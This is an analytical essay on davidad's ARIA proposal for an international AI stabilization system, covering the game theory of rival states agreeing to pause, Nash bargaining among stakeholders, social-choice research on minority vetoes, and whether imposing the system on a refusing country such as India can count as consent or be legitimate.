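Even players who prefer an agreement need confidence that their rival will keep it. In the ten-year case, a player should commit only if it thinks its rival is more than about 57% likely to commit. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would lead people to expect a 13-year process delivering 6% of the value. On those figures the agreement is still stable, but a player would have to be about 87% confident that its rival will commit.

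Seeing what a rival is doing would help, but Dalrymple's players choose only once and cannot respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh modelled a continuing contest in which two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, while self-interest alone can make them hold back if it is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or holding back can sustain itself.

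Fudenberg and Koh then supposed that a firm could hide new capabilities until it deployed them. This made restraint harder to sustain, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival reacted, and longer delays made cheating more tempting. This worry is realistic because AI companies already have internal models that outsiders cannot see.

Proof certificates would solve only part of this problem. A country could use one to show that a declared system meets the agreed specification, but not to show that it has no secret training run elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, proposed an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust one another.

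Agreement is also harder when rivals are unequal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far ahead may pause for fear of catastrophe, while a state that is behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake the leader. This cannot happen in Dalrymple's game, because his players have equal prospects. If it happened in reality, the coalition would again have to decide whether to use force against a state that refused.

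ARIA's efforts to build cooperation did not focus on the rivals who most needed to trust each other. In an updated version of the first thesis, Dalrymple planned joint workshops and research visits, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, Britain's vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The exempt countries include the United States but not China.

ARIA judged in its revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international consensus had become less likely. That makes the agreement a weaker basis for calling the plan consensual. It does not refute the game, because Dalrymple identified conditions under which an agreement would hold and did not predict that rivals would reach one in time.

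### States, leaders and citizens

The game treats each side as a single player, but a government that signs an agreement also has to control its companies, its armed forces and its successors. There may also be more than two sides. Suppose one defector is enough to restart the race, and each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying. In the ten-year case, a player facing five such rivals should still comply, though only narrowly, because the chance that all five comply is 59%. With six rivals, the chance falls to 53%, and the player should defect.

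Leaders' interests may also differ from those of their countries. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. The author replied that most government decision-makers do not yet take life extension into account, though the heads of AI laboratories might. An ageing leader who did consider it might take a risk that would be foolish for the country.

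A gain for a government is also not necessarily a gain for its people. Dalrymple's payoffs represent economic value, discounted at an interest rate, and a government could receive all of it without sharing it. A government might join mainly because the system would protect it from domestic opponents. Delay also affects citizens differently. A young person has a lot to gain from a ten-year process that makes catastrophe much less likely, but a patient with two years to live might prefer to gamble on faster medical progress. An agreement could therefore benefit a country on average without being a Pareto improvement for its citizens.

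### Agreement of the strong and agreement of the affected

Dalrymple's game shows that powerful rivals could agree voluntarily if they fear a race enough, they can trust each other, and the process is short enough. Such an agreement would be much better than one laboratory attacking the others, because the parties best able to resist the system would have accepted it.

A country with no advanced AI is not a player in the game. Suppose the United States and China both commit, and the system they build prevents Kenya from running large data centres without their permission. Kenya might still benefit, because its people would be far safer than in a race if the risk of catastrophe really fell from 50% to 0.6%. But they would not have agreed to it, so the system would still be unilateral towards them.

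Comparing the agreement with a race also makes it look more generous to Kenya than it is, because the United States and China would be the ones racing. They would be offering Kenya protection from a danger they had created, on terms they had settled between themselves. Any say Kenya had in those terms would depend on whether the founding coalition counted it as a stakeholder and how much weight Kenya received in the bargaining.

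## How the stakeholder bargaining would work

If Kenya became one of the stakeholders, AI assistants would turn its preferences into numbers, and the bargaining solver would combine them with everyone else's to choose a policy for the stakeholders to vote on. The outcome would depend mostly on what people decide before the solver runs.

### From preferences to a proposed policy

Stakeholders first have to express their preferences in a form a computer can use. Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues described a simple method in a May 2023 roadmap for a small prototype. The system asks a participant which features of a decision matter to her and suggests a way to measure each one. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. She then gives each feature a weight. The weighted sum is her utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her.

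Weighted sums are a poor way to express prohibitions. If a participant gives some weight to economic growth and some to avoiding deaths, enough growth will always make up for a death. The plan partly avoids this by checking policies against the safety requirements separately, so a policy that fails is rejected no matter how high its utility is.

Once AI has trained many candidate policies, the solver calculates each stakeholder's expected utility under each one. Expected utility is the average utility across the outcomes that the world model allows, weighted by their probability. But davidad's world model is a set of probability distributions, so each stakeholder has a range of expected utilities under a policy, and a cautious solver would use the lowest. That can undervalue a good policy. If a policy gives one party 8 and another 2 under one distribution, and the reverse under a second,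 each party's worst case is 2, even though their combined utility is always 10.

The solver then has to choose among the Pareto-optimal policies, those under which no stakeholder can gain without another losing. Turan and colleagues suggested doing this in two stages. The first lists the Pareto-optimal options, or a representative sample of them, and the second finds the best probability of choosing each one.

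Choosing between policies at random is useful when the parties cannot split something. For example, if the system's control centre can be in only one of two countries, each country might value hosting it at 10 and not hosting it at 0. A fair coin toss would give each an expected value of 5. davidad suggested using a source such as drand, a public service that produces random numbers anyone can verify, so that no party could rig the toss. The timing of the vote would matter, because a country that had accepted the toss might vote against the result after losing.

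### The Nash bargaining solution

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposed that the solver look for a Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950. For two parties, it is the outcome that maximizes this product:

```
(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)
```

u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the bargain, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if there is no bargain. The pair (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point. Each bracket is therefore one party's gain from agreeing. The solution considers only outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. Multiplying the gains favours outcomes in which both parties benefit, because the product is zero if either gains nothing.

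Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, each unit is worth the same to both, and each party gets 2 if they fail to agree. If the first party receives x, the product of their gains over no agreement is (x − 2)(8 − x), which is highest halfway between 2 and 8, so each party gets 5.

Now suppose the first party could secure 6 by acting alone. The product becomes (x − 6)(8 − x), and the first party gets 7. If acting alone would also leave the second party with nothing, the product is (x − 6)(10 − x), and the first party gets 8.

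| Disagreement point | Left to share | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 6 | (5, 5) |
| (6, 2) | 2 | (7, 3) |
| (6, 0) | 4 | (8, 2) |

In every case, each party receives its disagreement payoff plus half of what is left. The second party does worst in the last case. It gains 2 compared with being attacked, but ends up with what it would originally have had without any agreement, so the first party takes the whole benefit of cooperation without carrying out its threat.

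In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. The two solutions agree in the cases above, but they differ if the second party cannot use more than 5 units. Starting from (2, 2), the first party could then gain at most 6 and the second at most 3, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution splits the gains two to one, giving (6, 4). Nash's solution stays at (5, 5), because it does not change when options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, a country that could benefit enormously from advanced AI would receive more than one with modest uses for it.

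Neither rule protects someone who is not a party. If the two parties could increase their total from 10 to 12 by moving a dangerous activity to a third country, which would lose 5, Nash's solution would give them 6 each. The third country's loss does not appear in the product. If the third country were also a party, with a disagreement payoff of 0, it would have to receive at least 5 in compensation. That would leave the other two with at most 7, less than the 10 they could share without harming it, so they would not move the activity.

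### Power, threats and the random dictator

If the disagreement point reflects the parties' real power, a party that can do without the others gets a larger share. A laboratory that could disable its rivals' chips would have a higher disagreement payoff, and its rivals would have lower ones, so it could benefit from a pivotal act that it never carried out. Parties who expected to bargain this way would have a reason to build such weapons first, or to bluff about having them. In the original example, claiming to be able to secure 4 instead of 2 would raise a party's share from 5 to 6.

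Dalrymple proposed a disagreement point that ignores such threats. He would compare each bargain with a "random dictator" policy, in which a lottery picks one stakeholder to decide everything. If each of two parties has an ideal policy worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, the lottery gives each an expected value of 5. A compromise worth 8 to each would leave both better off by 3.

This treats strong and weak parties equally, but strong parties may refuse to take part. When two parties divide 10 units, the random dictator gives each an expected 5, and the solver can't improve on that. A party that could secure 6 alone would refuse an equal split unless cooperation raised the total above 12, for instance by preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise destroy much of what they were dividing. Equal terms are therefore most realistic when everyone, including the strongest party, fears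 a race.

A commenter on the list raised another problem, which is that a few fanatics could dominate the bargaining. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI would be very good at torturing them. Suppose there are 1,000 people, one of them a fanatic. A good outcome is worth 10 to each person, but if the fanatic wins the lottery, everyone else gets −1,000,000. The chance of that is only 0.1%, but it lowers everyone else's disagreement payoff to about −990, so they would count even a dreadful settlement as a gain.

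The commenter added that the idea of a Pareto improvement has strange implications when people have such preferences. Relieving a heretic's pain would make the fanatic worse off, so it would not be a Pareto improvement.

The list partly answers this, since Dalrymple also wanted every plan to respect safety criteria, including people's natural boundaries. If the random dictator could choose only policies that met those criteria, the fanatic's threat would be much weaker. But the stakeholders would then rely on the safety specification for protection, and they would need some other way to agree on it.

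### The review before deployment

The baseline would be a random-dictator lottery for the solver and the status quo for the final vote. The solver could therefore select a policy that was better than the lottery for everyone but worse than the status quo for some.

The party that could secure 6 alone but received 5 would be in this position. If it held most of the voting weight, it could block the policy. Otherwise, the others could outvote it, but it could still leave and act alone unless the coalition was ready to stop it by force.

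Weak parties have the opposite problem. A small country might vote for a bad policy because the status quo was a race that would be even worse, or it might vote against the policy and lose. The product in the Nash solution requires every party to end up no worse than its disagreement payoff, but a weighted majority vote can leave a party worse off than the status quo. Giving every stakeholder a veto would prevent this, though a single stakeholder could then delay the system until it was too late.

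### Choices that people have to make first

Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, ethnic groups, companies, generations or even future people, and how they would be represented. Whoever organizes the bargaining would have to answer these questions before anyone could run the solver.

The answer affects the result even if the same people are represented. In the earlier example, two parties start at (2, 2) and agree on (5, 5). If the first party registers as two stakeholders, each with a disagreement payoff of 1, the solver splits the 6 units of gains three ways. The first party's two halves then get 3 each, or 6 together, and the second party gets 4. The European Union would have a similar reason to send 27 delegations rather than one.

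Weights can correct for this or make it worse. In a weighted version of Nash's solution, the parties divide the gains in proportion to their weights. With weights of 5 to 1, a bargain starting from (2, 2) would end at (7, 3), which is what the first party would get with equal weights if it could secure 6 alone. Military power could therefore affect the result through the weights even if the designers kept it out of the disagreement point.

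No choice of these weights is neutral. Equal weight for every country would put Tuvalu on a par with India, while weighting by population would give India more than 100,000 times as much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that population weighting, equal weighting, consensus and helping the worst-off all encode different moral priorities. It adds that a safety constraint changes which views can influence the result, so researchers should report who defined the constraint and whether it falls harder on some populations. For example, a limit on new data centres would fall much harder on countries that had not already built theirs.

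The parties may also disagree about the facts. Accepting a different world model from each stakeholder, as Dalrymple intended, prevents the strongest party from imposing its model on the others, but it can produce agreements that rest on error. Suppose two parties can either split 10 units equally or hold a contest in which the winner takes everything, and each believes it has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 8 units from the contest, so a solver that uses each party's own model will choose the contest. They cannot both be right, and on average they will get 5 each.

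Dalrymple's stated aim would help here, because he wanted bargains to be close to Pareto improvements both in people's own judgement and by an impersonal measure of well-being. But someone has to choose the shared model and shared measure that the second test requires.

Nash's solution avoids the difficulty of comparing utilities between people. Multiplying all of one party's utilities by 1,000 leaves the choice of outcome unchanged, so stakeholders cannot get more simply by using bigger numbers. The drawback is that the solver cannot distinguish a party whose next unit would provide clean water from one whose next unit would make electricity slightly cheaper. A rule that maximized total well-being could distinguish them, but only if the stakeholders first agreed on how to measure different people's well-being on one scale.

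### What researchers have built and tested

The solver has had little testing. By May 2023, Dalrymple had written code for the two-party case, with the random dictator as the disagreement point. Turan and colleagues wanted to extend it to more parties and try it on practical decisions such as allocating research funds, participatory budgeting and running electricity grids. In their simplest version, a council of experts would write down the likely effects of each option, which is much simpler than building a formal model of the world.

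In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million for projects of up to 18 months on the social side of the problem. It asked for ways to bargain over irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance, and for tools to help the public deliberate about safety specifications. It also asked for ways to elicit "societal risk curves", which nuclear regulators use to show how often people will tolerate accidents of different sizes. A society might accept an accident that kills ten people once a century, but one that kills a thousand only once in 100,000 years. Dalrymple's example specification could not express such a curve, because it treats harm to one person and harm to a billion as the same event.

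ARIA funded six teams, two of which work directly on the inputs to the bargaining. Markus Brill's team studies how to aggregate safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation studies deliberative specifications. The other four work on AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, the governance of AI research organizations, and ways to verify safety without revealing private information.

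Brill's team works in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this field is well placed to handle conflicting human input to AI. Halpern's survey of the work since then, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), points out that common training methods assume people share an underlying view that developers can recover by asking enough people. When people really disagree, developers have to choose a rule for combining their views, even if they don't notice they are choosing one. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) compares AI systems that take no input from the people they affect to an extreme form of dictatorship, since an ordinary dictatorship at least takes the dictator's preferences into account.

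Classical voting theory deals with choices among a few candidates, but an AI model can have billions of adjustable parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to handle that many parameters when each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the 2023 roadmap. Maximizing total welfare then becomes a standard linear optimization problem. The method also works with other social objectives, which is encouraging for a bargaining solver, though a weighted sum is a very simple model of what a country wants.

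The most relevant result from ARIA's teams is in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's project. The paper examines when a society should refuse "collective consent" to an option. Each voter gives every option a utility and says which options she finds acceptable. A rule then returns a list of permitted options, which may be empty, and someone else chooses from the list later. Producing this list is more like writing a safety specification than choosing a policy.

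Dong and colleagues considered three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. For the second, they adapted a rule called the proportional veto core. A quarter of the voters can together block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than three-quarters of the options to it. Larger groups can block more of their least-liked options.

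This protects minorities but can permit options that almost nobody likes if the opponents are too divided to block them. The researchers therefore proposed an "approval-weighted" version, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option. Out of 100 voters, 10 can block about 11% of the options (10/90) if the other 90 accept them, and 40 can block about 67% (40/60) if the other 60 accept them. Half of the voters can block everything, so no option passes unless at least half accept it.

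They tested these rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people judged four AI answers to an ethical question, and 60 cases based on a survey of 301 people about who should receive a donated kidney. The table shows how often each rule permitted at least one option with a given fault.

| Rule | Fewer than half accept it: AI answers | Fewer than half accept it: kidneys | A minority should be able to block it: AI answers | A minority should be able to block it: kidneys |
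|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority threshold | 0 of 319 | 0 of 60 | 50 of 319 | 37 of 60 |
| Proportional veto | 52 of 319 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 319 | 0 of 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto | 0 of 319 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 319 | 0 of 60 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the mathematics, so the simpler rules' failure rates on real opinions are more informative. Majority approval alone would have overridden a strongly objecting minority in more than half of the kidney cases. The approval-weighted rule was also flawed, because in the 175 AI cases where everyone accepted at least one answer, it usually permitted others as well. Adding a test that compares options in pairs removed the extra answers but left very few options in some cases.

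The study is good evidence that a specification can protect minorities without giving every individual a veto. It is much weaker evidence about bargaining between states. The rules assume that voters tell the truth, and a government negotiating over a stabilization system would have strong reasons to lie. The kidney data also illustrate the problem of the missing party, because the survey respondents voted on potential recipients who had no vote themselves.

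The protection a minority veto gives also depends on who writes the list of options. Suppose the founding coalition proposes 100 policies, all of which allow the system to switch off a small country's data centres. If that country and its allies hold 10% of the votes, they can block 11 of the policies but must still live under one of the other 89. Control of the agenda-setting system in davidad's plan could therefore matter more than the voting rule.

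ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026 still lists preference aggregation and bargaining among its open challenges, including when the solver has only partial information about people's attitudes to risk. ARIA had planned to open a call for a second, £1 million phase of social research in late 2026, but the only open call on its programme page is for cybersecurity.

### Whether preferences are the right input

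Even a perfect solver would have only the stakeholders' utilities, which measure how much they like each outcome but not why. Two health ministers might both strongly oppose a limit on data centres, one because he wants to develop AI weapons in secret and the other because she needs the computers to run hospitals. Their utilities could be identical, but a negotiator who knew their reasons could exempt hospitals and satisfy the second minister without helping the first.

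In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose using "thick models of value" to align AI and institutions together. Joe Edelman and his co-author Ryan Lowe lead ARIA's team on formal models of society. A richer description of values could help the solver find better compromises, but it would also give whoever designed the description more influence over the result. A stakeholder can easily check that the system has recorded which of two outcomes she prefers, but would find it harder to check that it has understood her reasons.

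Deliberation is another way to bring reasons in, because people can explain their objections and change their minds before anyone records their preferences. Ovadya's team has taken this approach in a project that the AI & Democracy Foundation's page *Adoption* describes as designing and coordinating deliberative processes that define formal safety specifications for advanced AI. The team does not appear to have published a design or results yet, so it is unclear how a citizens' assembly would turn its conclusions into formulas or check that the formulas matched what its members intended.

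## Whether a bargain among representatives amounts to consent

Even a perfect solver would not settle whether the people subject to its result had agreed to it. The hardest case is a country that refuses. Suppose the United States and China lead 150 states through the whole procedure, and they choose a policy that limits how much computing power any country may use to train AI outside the verified system. India, which has its own AI programme, sends observers to the talks but never accepts the voting rule, and its parliament rejects the policy by a large majority. The coalition deploys the system anyway, and the system shuts down the Indian data centres that exceed the limit.

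### Actual, majority, tacit and hypothetical consent

A government that signs the bargain gives actual consent. India has not signed, so the coalition would have to argue that the majority's vote counts as India's agreement, that India's conduct implies agreement, or that India would have agreed under other conditions.

The classic argument for majority consent comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, but that once people have all agreed to form a community, the majority may decide for everyone. He argued that a community that needed unanimity for every decision would soon collapse, because illness and business keep people away and opinions differ. In his account, the majority's authority depends on an earlier, unanimous decision to join.

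By this reasoning, a state that accepted the voting rule and then lost the vote has consented to the result, but India has not consented. davidad's plan would let a weighted majority replace majority voting with another rule, but that doesn't help, because everyone bound by the first rule would still have to accept that first rule.

Locke also thought people may form a community without asking outsiders, since they are "left as they were". The coalition can't claim this about India. In the comments on his original post, davidad hoped that a specification would guarantee everyone at least enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living. That would protect Indian incomes, but it would not leave India free to run its AI programme.

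On Locke's broader account of tacit consent, anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so. The coalition might similarly argue that India accepts the system by enjoying a world without rogue AI. But Locke allows someone who has given only tacit consent to end the obligation by leaving, and then to join another country or start a new one on unoccupied land. India could not end its obligation this way, because it cannot leave the world that the system protects.

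In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argued that leaving a country was rarely a real option. He asked whether a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is free to emigrate. One might as well claim, he wrote, that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying aboard a ship, though he was carried on asleep and would drown if he left. For Hume, conduct implies consent only where people think they have a choice. His best example of implied consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. A state that bought AI services from the coalition on published terms would be in a similar position, but a state that merely benefited from the system would not.

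The philosopher A. John Simmons set out stricter conditions in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their agreement, have enough time and an easy way to object, and would not suffer severely for objecting. If a small country kept quiet for fear of sanctions, its silence would fail the last condition. Simmons concluded that very few citizens of modern states have consented to their governments. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* counts him among the best-known philosophical anarchists, who deny that existing states have the authority they claim.

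That leaves hypothetical consent. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, tastes or convictions. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was willing to assume that they would choose Rawls's principles, but asked why this should bind anyone who had never made the choice, since a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

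In one of his examples, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have accepted that price on Monday. Likewise, even if India would have welcomed the limit before its researchers made a breakthrough, the coalition cannot hold India to an agreement that nobody offered at the time.

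In another example, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to abandon such hands if asked before the game. Dworkin thought this showed only that abandoning the hand is fair, which the first player could have argued directly. The coalition could likewise argue that India objects only because it is ahead, and that any country without an immediate stake would accept the limit. That may be a good argument that the limit is fair, but it does not show that India agreed to it.

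### The case for consent through representatives

The coalition's defenders could still argue that the procedure as a whole produces consent:

1. Everyone whom the system affects has a representative in the bargaining.
2. The people represented have authorized their representatives.
3. The representatives bargain without duress.
4. Any party that the result would bind can refuse it.
5. The result therefore binds only those who have agreed to it.

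The conclusion follows, but each of the premises is difficult to satisfy.

#### Representation

People who have not been born cannot appoint representatives. According to davidad, the founding coalition might set the time limit of the system's high-level policy at "some number of decades", so a child born the year after deployment might reach adulthood under it. Locke held that a father's promises do not bind his children, although he can attach conditions to the land he leaves them. Later generations would inherit a stabilization system's infrastructure in a similar way, but unlike Locke's heir, they could not refuse the inheritance.

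A trustee could speak for future people in the bargaining. Some of what they would want is easy to guess, since almost anyone would prefer to inherit a world that has not suffered a catastrophe. Dworkin accepted this kind of guess when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would agree to a transfusion were he awake, that helps to justify giving him one. But Dworkin's reason was that the man's will already inclined that way, so he lost nothing by not being asked. Future people do not yet have a will, so a trustee cannot consent for them, even though the trustee can protect their interests.

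Asking them later would be better. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) suggest in a footnote to *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* that states could periodically reaffirm the treaties that create international bodies. If the system's mandate expired every ten years unless its members renewed it, young adults would at least have a say in whether it continued. This would work only if the members could still switch the system off.

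#### Authorization

Many governments have no authority from their people that they could pass on to an international institution. Buchanan, a philosopher, and Keohane, a political scientist, reject the view that the consent of states makes such an institution legitimate. They argue that many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights, so when such a state signs an agreement, "there is no legitimacy to transfer".

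In the example, China helps lead the coalition but does not hold competitive national elections, so its signature commits the Chinese state without showing that 1.4 billion people agree. India's refusal comes from an elected parliament. Counting signatures would mean treating China's signature as consent and India's refusal as an obstacle, although the refusal is much better evidence of what a population wants.

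Citizens' assemblies, which davidad suggested, could avoid relying on governments. But an autocratic government could screen an assembly's members or punish them for what they said. Excluding autocracies would leave their people unrepresented, and the plan needs some of those states to cooperate.

Democracies have a milder version of the problem. Voters choose a parliament, the parliament supports a government, the government appoints negotiators, and the negotiators give preferences to a solver. Buchanan and Keohane argue that as such a chain gets longer, the popular will eventually has only a nominal effect on how officials use their power. A campaign promise to reduce AI risks does not authorize a negotiator to give up the country's data centres. Parliaments could partly solve this by voting on the final policy after reading davidad's planned reports on its likely effects. But the coalition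 would then have to accept the result if a parliament, such as India's, voted no.

#### Duress and threat advantage

Some pressure is compatible with consent. Dworkin imagined a card player who accepts a rule he dislikes because his opponent insists on it and he badly wants to play. He cannot later complain of duress, because his opponent had no obligation to play with him, whereas a robber's victim can, because the robber had no right to threaten her. Whether a bad alternative invalidates an agreement therefore depends on how the alternative came about and whether the other party has a right to impose it.

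Suppose now that India does sign. Its signature could mean very different things in three situations.

In one case, criminals are about to release a dangerous AI, and the coalition offers to protect India if it accepts the limit. India has little choice, but the coalition did not create the danger. India's consent is like a patient's consent to urgent surgery, and is valid unless the coalition exploits the emergency to demand far more than the protection is worth.

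In another case, the United States and China announce that they will resume racing each other unless India signs. They could say that, like the card player, they are only declining to cooperate. But if a race would endanger everyone, it is doubtful that they have a right to run one. They would be asking for India's signature in exchange for stopping something they should not do anyway.

In the last case, the coalition tells India that the system will shut down India's data centres whether or not it signs, but that signatories will get a seat on the supervisory board. India signs to get the seat. This is very close to robbery. The signature shows that India prefers being restrained with a seat to being restrained without one, which is no evidence that it accepts the restraint.

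International law recognizes part of this distinction. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The rule does not mention economic pressure, and lawyers disagree about when disabling computers remotely counts as force.

The solver cannot detect duress because it considers each party's payoffs but not how they came about. The previous section's numerical example showed that a party that can attack may receive a larger share without attacking. Rawls objected to this kind of bargaining in *A Theory of Justice*, arguing that giving each party what its "threat advantage" can secure is not a principle of justice. This is partly why the people in his thought experiment do not know their own strengths and so cannot bargain from them.

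Agreements can be unfair even when nobody makes threats. In *Justice: An Un-original Position* (1976), Neil MacCormick imagined a group in which two-thirds of the people are white and one-third are black, and asked what would stop the larger group from agreeing to a society that permanently disadvantages the smaller. Efficient bargaining does not prevent this. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which advocates coalitions that bargain efficiently, concedes that Coase's theorem, the economic result behind the idea, does not address whether the distribution is fair.

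Dalrymple's random dictator would keep threats out of the solver's calculation, but not out of a government's decision about whether to take part.

A defender of the plan could reply that this sets the standard too high. Buchanan and Keohane themselves observe that joining the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary" even for a weak democracy, because staying out would be so costly. If such pressure invalidated agreements, weak states could rarely make a valid one. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that powerful states generally threaten weak ones more outside institutions than within them.

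This is a good reason for a weak state to join, but a state can benefit from an arrangement it did not freely accept. The coalition could make consent more credible by promising, before bargaining starts, not to penalize states for refusing. It could also offer basic protection from rogue AI to states that stay out.

#### The right to refuse

India cannot refuse the limit it objects to. The coalition might claim that India can refuse, since it does not have to join, pay contributions or send anyone to the supervisory board. But by refusing these, India only loses its influence over a rule that still applies to it.

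Democracy within the coalition does not make up for this either. Hume pointed out that the Achaean League forced some cities to join, even though he thought its members enjoyed the freest democracy of the ancient world. Those cities had not consented, however fairly the league's members treated one another.

The coalition's better reply is that India's programme endangers people in other countries who have not agreed to the risk, but this is an argument from self-defence, not consent. The argument from representation can therefore work for states that sign freely on behalf of people who authorized them, but not for India. A stabilization system covering the whole world would need another justification unless every state agreed.

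### Legitimacy without unanimous consent

The coalition could point out that India's government taxes and polices people who never agreed to its authority. Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government but thought it had almost never been the actual one. Even in England's revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority in a body of seven hundred changed the monarchy for nearly ten million people. If legitimacy required everyone's consent, no large state would be legitimate.

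This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects the system merely because some people did not agree to it. But Indians who oppose their government can vote against it, challenge it in court and campaign to replace it. India would have no comparable rights in the coalition unless the coalition created them. Hume also observed that rulers pay least attention to the people's consent when founding a new government, and that subjects eventually accept a usurper's family. If India accepted the system after twenty years, that would not show the coalition had been entitled to impose it.

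#### Fair procedure and accountability

Buchanan and Keohane propose a standard for international institutions that requires less than democracy but more than states' signatures. An institution should have the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and should act as it claims to. It should also give outsiders the information they need to challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

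Their standard does not give every democracy a veto. They argue that opposition from a democracy fighting an unjust war would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. The coalition could compare India to such a state, but it would need evidence that India's programme was dangerous enough to justify the comparison, and it would be judging its own case. A finding that the programme was that dangerous would be much more credible if it came from an independent panel that could inspect the programme and rule against the coalition.

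For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability consists of standards that officials must meet, information about whether they meet them, and penalties if they do not. Who holds officials accountable also matters. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A stabilization system that answered only to the United States and China would have the same fault. To be accountable more widely, the system would have to enable states outside the founding coalition, including India, to obtain information about its decisions, challenge them and impose some penalty for abuses.

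The operators would also have to apply the rules consistently. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that during the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. The system's claim to legitimacy would suffer if it overlooked a secret data centre in an allied country while shutting down India's, even if India had broken the limit.

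Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might be legitimate without meeting every condition if there is no acceptable alternative, the situation without it would be grim enough, and it is able and willing to correct its faults. Supporters of a stabilization system would appeal to this exception. They would have to show that the system was likely to correct its faults, which would be difficult if it had become too powerful for anyone to reform.

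The standard may also be too lenient for this purpose. Buchanan and Keohane designed it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which generally do not wield coercive power, and they thought it inappropriate to hold such bodies to the stronger requirements that philosophers apply to states. A system that can shut down a country's data centres is more like a state. Meeting their standard would therefore strengthen the coalition's case but would not establish a right to coerce India.

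#### Service to those governed

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority's legitimacy depends on how well it serves the people subject to it, a view he called the "service conception" and revised and defended in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). Roughly, an authority is legitimate for someone if she does better at what she already has reason to do by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. A patient has reason to take the right dose of a drug, and will usually do so more reliably by following a pharmacist's instructions than by working out the dose herself.

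India already has good reason not to cause a catastrophe. If the system predicts the dangers of large training runs better than Indian regulators do, India may do better by following the system's directives about those runs. The coalition would have to show that the system's judgement is better, and a proof that depends on the coalition's world model would not be enough by itself. The system would also have authority only over matters on which its judgement is better, so knowing more about training runs would not entitle it to decide how India allocates computers between hospitals and universities.

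Raz added that it must be more important to decide the matter correctly than to decide it for oneself. A country's choice of constitution might fail that condition even if an outside expert would choose better. Preventing a disaster that would kill people in other countries is more likely to meet it.

Critics of Raz have argued that political authority requires a special connection between rulers and ruled, such as consent. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain democratic authority, which does not depend entirely on whether democratic decisions are correct. This objection is convincing in India's case. Even if India's parliament is wrong about the limit, its vote carries some weight because it comes from people deciding how to govern themselves. A coalition would need a reason beyond being better informed to override that vote.

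#### Necessity and self-defence

Necessity is the most direct answer to India's refusal, because people may defend themselves without the attacker's consent. Hume appealed to necessity in a broader sense, arguing that people must obey governments because society could not survive otherwise. He thought promises bind for the same reason, so he saw no point in deriving the duty to obey from a promise. His argument supports having some government, but it does not show that this coalition should govern India's AI.

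Self-defence would require the coalition to have good evidence of a grave danger, use the least harmful method that would work, keep the harm in proportion to the danger, and stop when the danger had passed. If inspectors could identify one dangerous training run, the system could stop that run and leave the other data centres alone. A blanket limit would be easier to defend if nobody could tell dangerous runs from safe ones.

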